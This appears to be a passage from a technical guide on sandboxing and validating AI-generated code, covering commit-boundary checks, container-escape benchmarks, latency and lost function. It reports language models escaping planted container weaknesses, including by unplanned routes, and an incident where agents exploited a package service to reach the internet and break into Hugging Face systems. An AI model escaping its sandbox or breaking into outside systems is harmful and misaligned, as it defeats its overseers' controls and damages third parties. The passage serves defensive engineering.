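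This helps with commands whose text doesn't reveal what they do. In the paper's example, the same clean-up command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines the command differently.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. On 682 development tasks, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 14.8–21.2% for the others. On 102 tasks where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, the rates were 7.8% for Caper and 35.3–94.1% for the others. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. The team built the second set of tasks itself and ran each system once per task, so an independent test would be useful. The remaining harm shows that a model can misjudge a command even with a record of its effects.

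Restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email. *Cordon* (2026), which describes another commit-boundary design, notes that undoing outside effects can be hard or impossible. For this reason, Caper's tests ran with the network switched off. If the sales application ever sends reports, it should put each message in an outbox and send it only after the check.

Some products already place the check after the agent has done its work. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot's cloud agent works on an isolated branch with restricted network access, and that a person reviews the proposed changes. *Aegis OS* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement on a developer's own computer, where the agent works freely on a copy of the project and the developer approves the combined changes once instead of approving every command.

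### Sandboxes fail too

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether language models can break out of containers. Each of its 18 scenarios has a known weakness: four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs a container or the container's settings, and six the kernel. The model gets a command line inside the container and succeeds if it reads a secret file outside. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a successful escape doesn't endanger the researchers' own computers.

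In the first tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts. They usually succeeded in the easiest scenarios, which include common configuration mistakes, but never at the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. Many attempts cost around a dollar.

Within two months, the researchers had to update the paper. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original, so the improvement doesn't come from the model alone. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding. A real operator might notice such a crash, which would also end the attack.

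These results don't give the probability that a model would escape from a well-maintained container. The researchers planted the weaknesses, told the models to escape, and left out active monitoring. Most scenarios also gave the model administrator rights inside the container.

But the models also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't planned, two of which relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine layer. If specialists can leave such an opening in a test of sandbox security, an ordinary developer can too. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends virtualisation as the bare minimum, with a container inside it.

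Code can also escape through a service it is permitted to use. In July 2026, OpenAI was running security evaluations in which its models had no direct internet access but could use an internal service that supplied software packages. According to the company's incident report, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

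GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that a program that can take over an allowlisted service can reach whatever that service can contact. This also applies to the sales application's exchange-rate service. GitLab recommends restricting what such a service can connect to, blocking functions its users don't need, and monitoring it for unusual activity. More simply, the application could download the rates and put them in the sandbox as a file, so that the program needs no network access.

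The head of the software company Coder argues in TechRadar that the OpenAI sandbox was simply badly built. Tighter limits on the package service might well have contained the attack, but good configuration can't remove a flaw that nobody knows about. OpenAI now requires virtual machines and two independent layers of network control for high-risk code, and concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

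### What the validator still adds

Even when the code will run in a sandbox, `validate_code` can reject a broken program before the application starts a virtual machine for it. It can also give the model a message such as "Line 3 imports a library that isn't installed", which is easier to act on than a failed connection or a timeout.

The validator also prevents accidents within the program's permitted area. The sandbox allows a program to overwrite its own copy of the sales data halfway through a calculation, but a rule against writing to the input file would catch the ordinary ways of doing so. A scan for weaknesses is still useful for any script that will later run outside the sandbox.

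Records from the validator help the developer investigate problems. Maloyan's design stores the code, result, estimated risk and time of every accepted run. The sales application should record rejected programs too.

A sandbox lets the developer relax rules that mainly block legitimate code. For example, `validate_code` could allow `open`, since the program can open only the files in its sandbox. NVIDIA considers lists of forbidden commands largely redundant when the operating system enforces the limits, though they can still help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

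### Delay and lost function

Starting a new Docker container takes 200–500 milliseconds, according to Maloyan, or about 50 if the application keeps some ready. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the small virtual machines used by E2B, a sandbox provider, start in under 200 milliseconds. According to *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor adds 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% to the time to read files in sequence. The model in that system took 500–3,000 milliseconds to reply, so its users would hardly notice the added delay.

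The delay matters more for an agent that runs hundreds of short snippets, a point *Sandlock* makes about a Python call that takes only 50 milliseconds. Loading packages and data can also take time after the sandbox starts. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this delay by preparing a set of small snapshots, each with the packages and data that some programs need. It started 3 to 22 times faster than existing approaches with the same storage, and complete runs were 1.3 to 3.3 times faster. The sales application could keep one snapshot with pandas already loaded.

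Lost function can be a larger cost than delay. Maloyan and Namiot measured it for agents that use several outside tools, by restricting how data could pass from one tool to another:

| Data passing between tools | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Blocking all transfers stopped most attacks, but the agents then failed at about a third of the tasks they could otherwise complete. A task such as reading a settings file and then querying a database requires data to pass between tools. The sales application can avoid most of these failures because its program needs only a table and some exchange rates, which the application can supply before the program starts.
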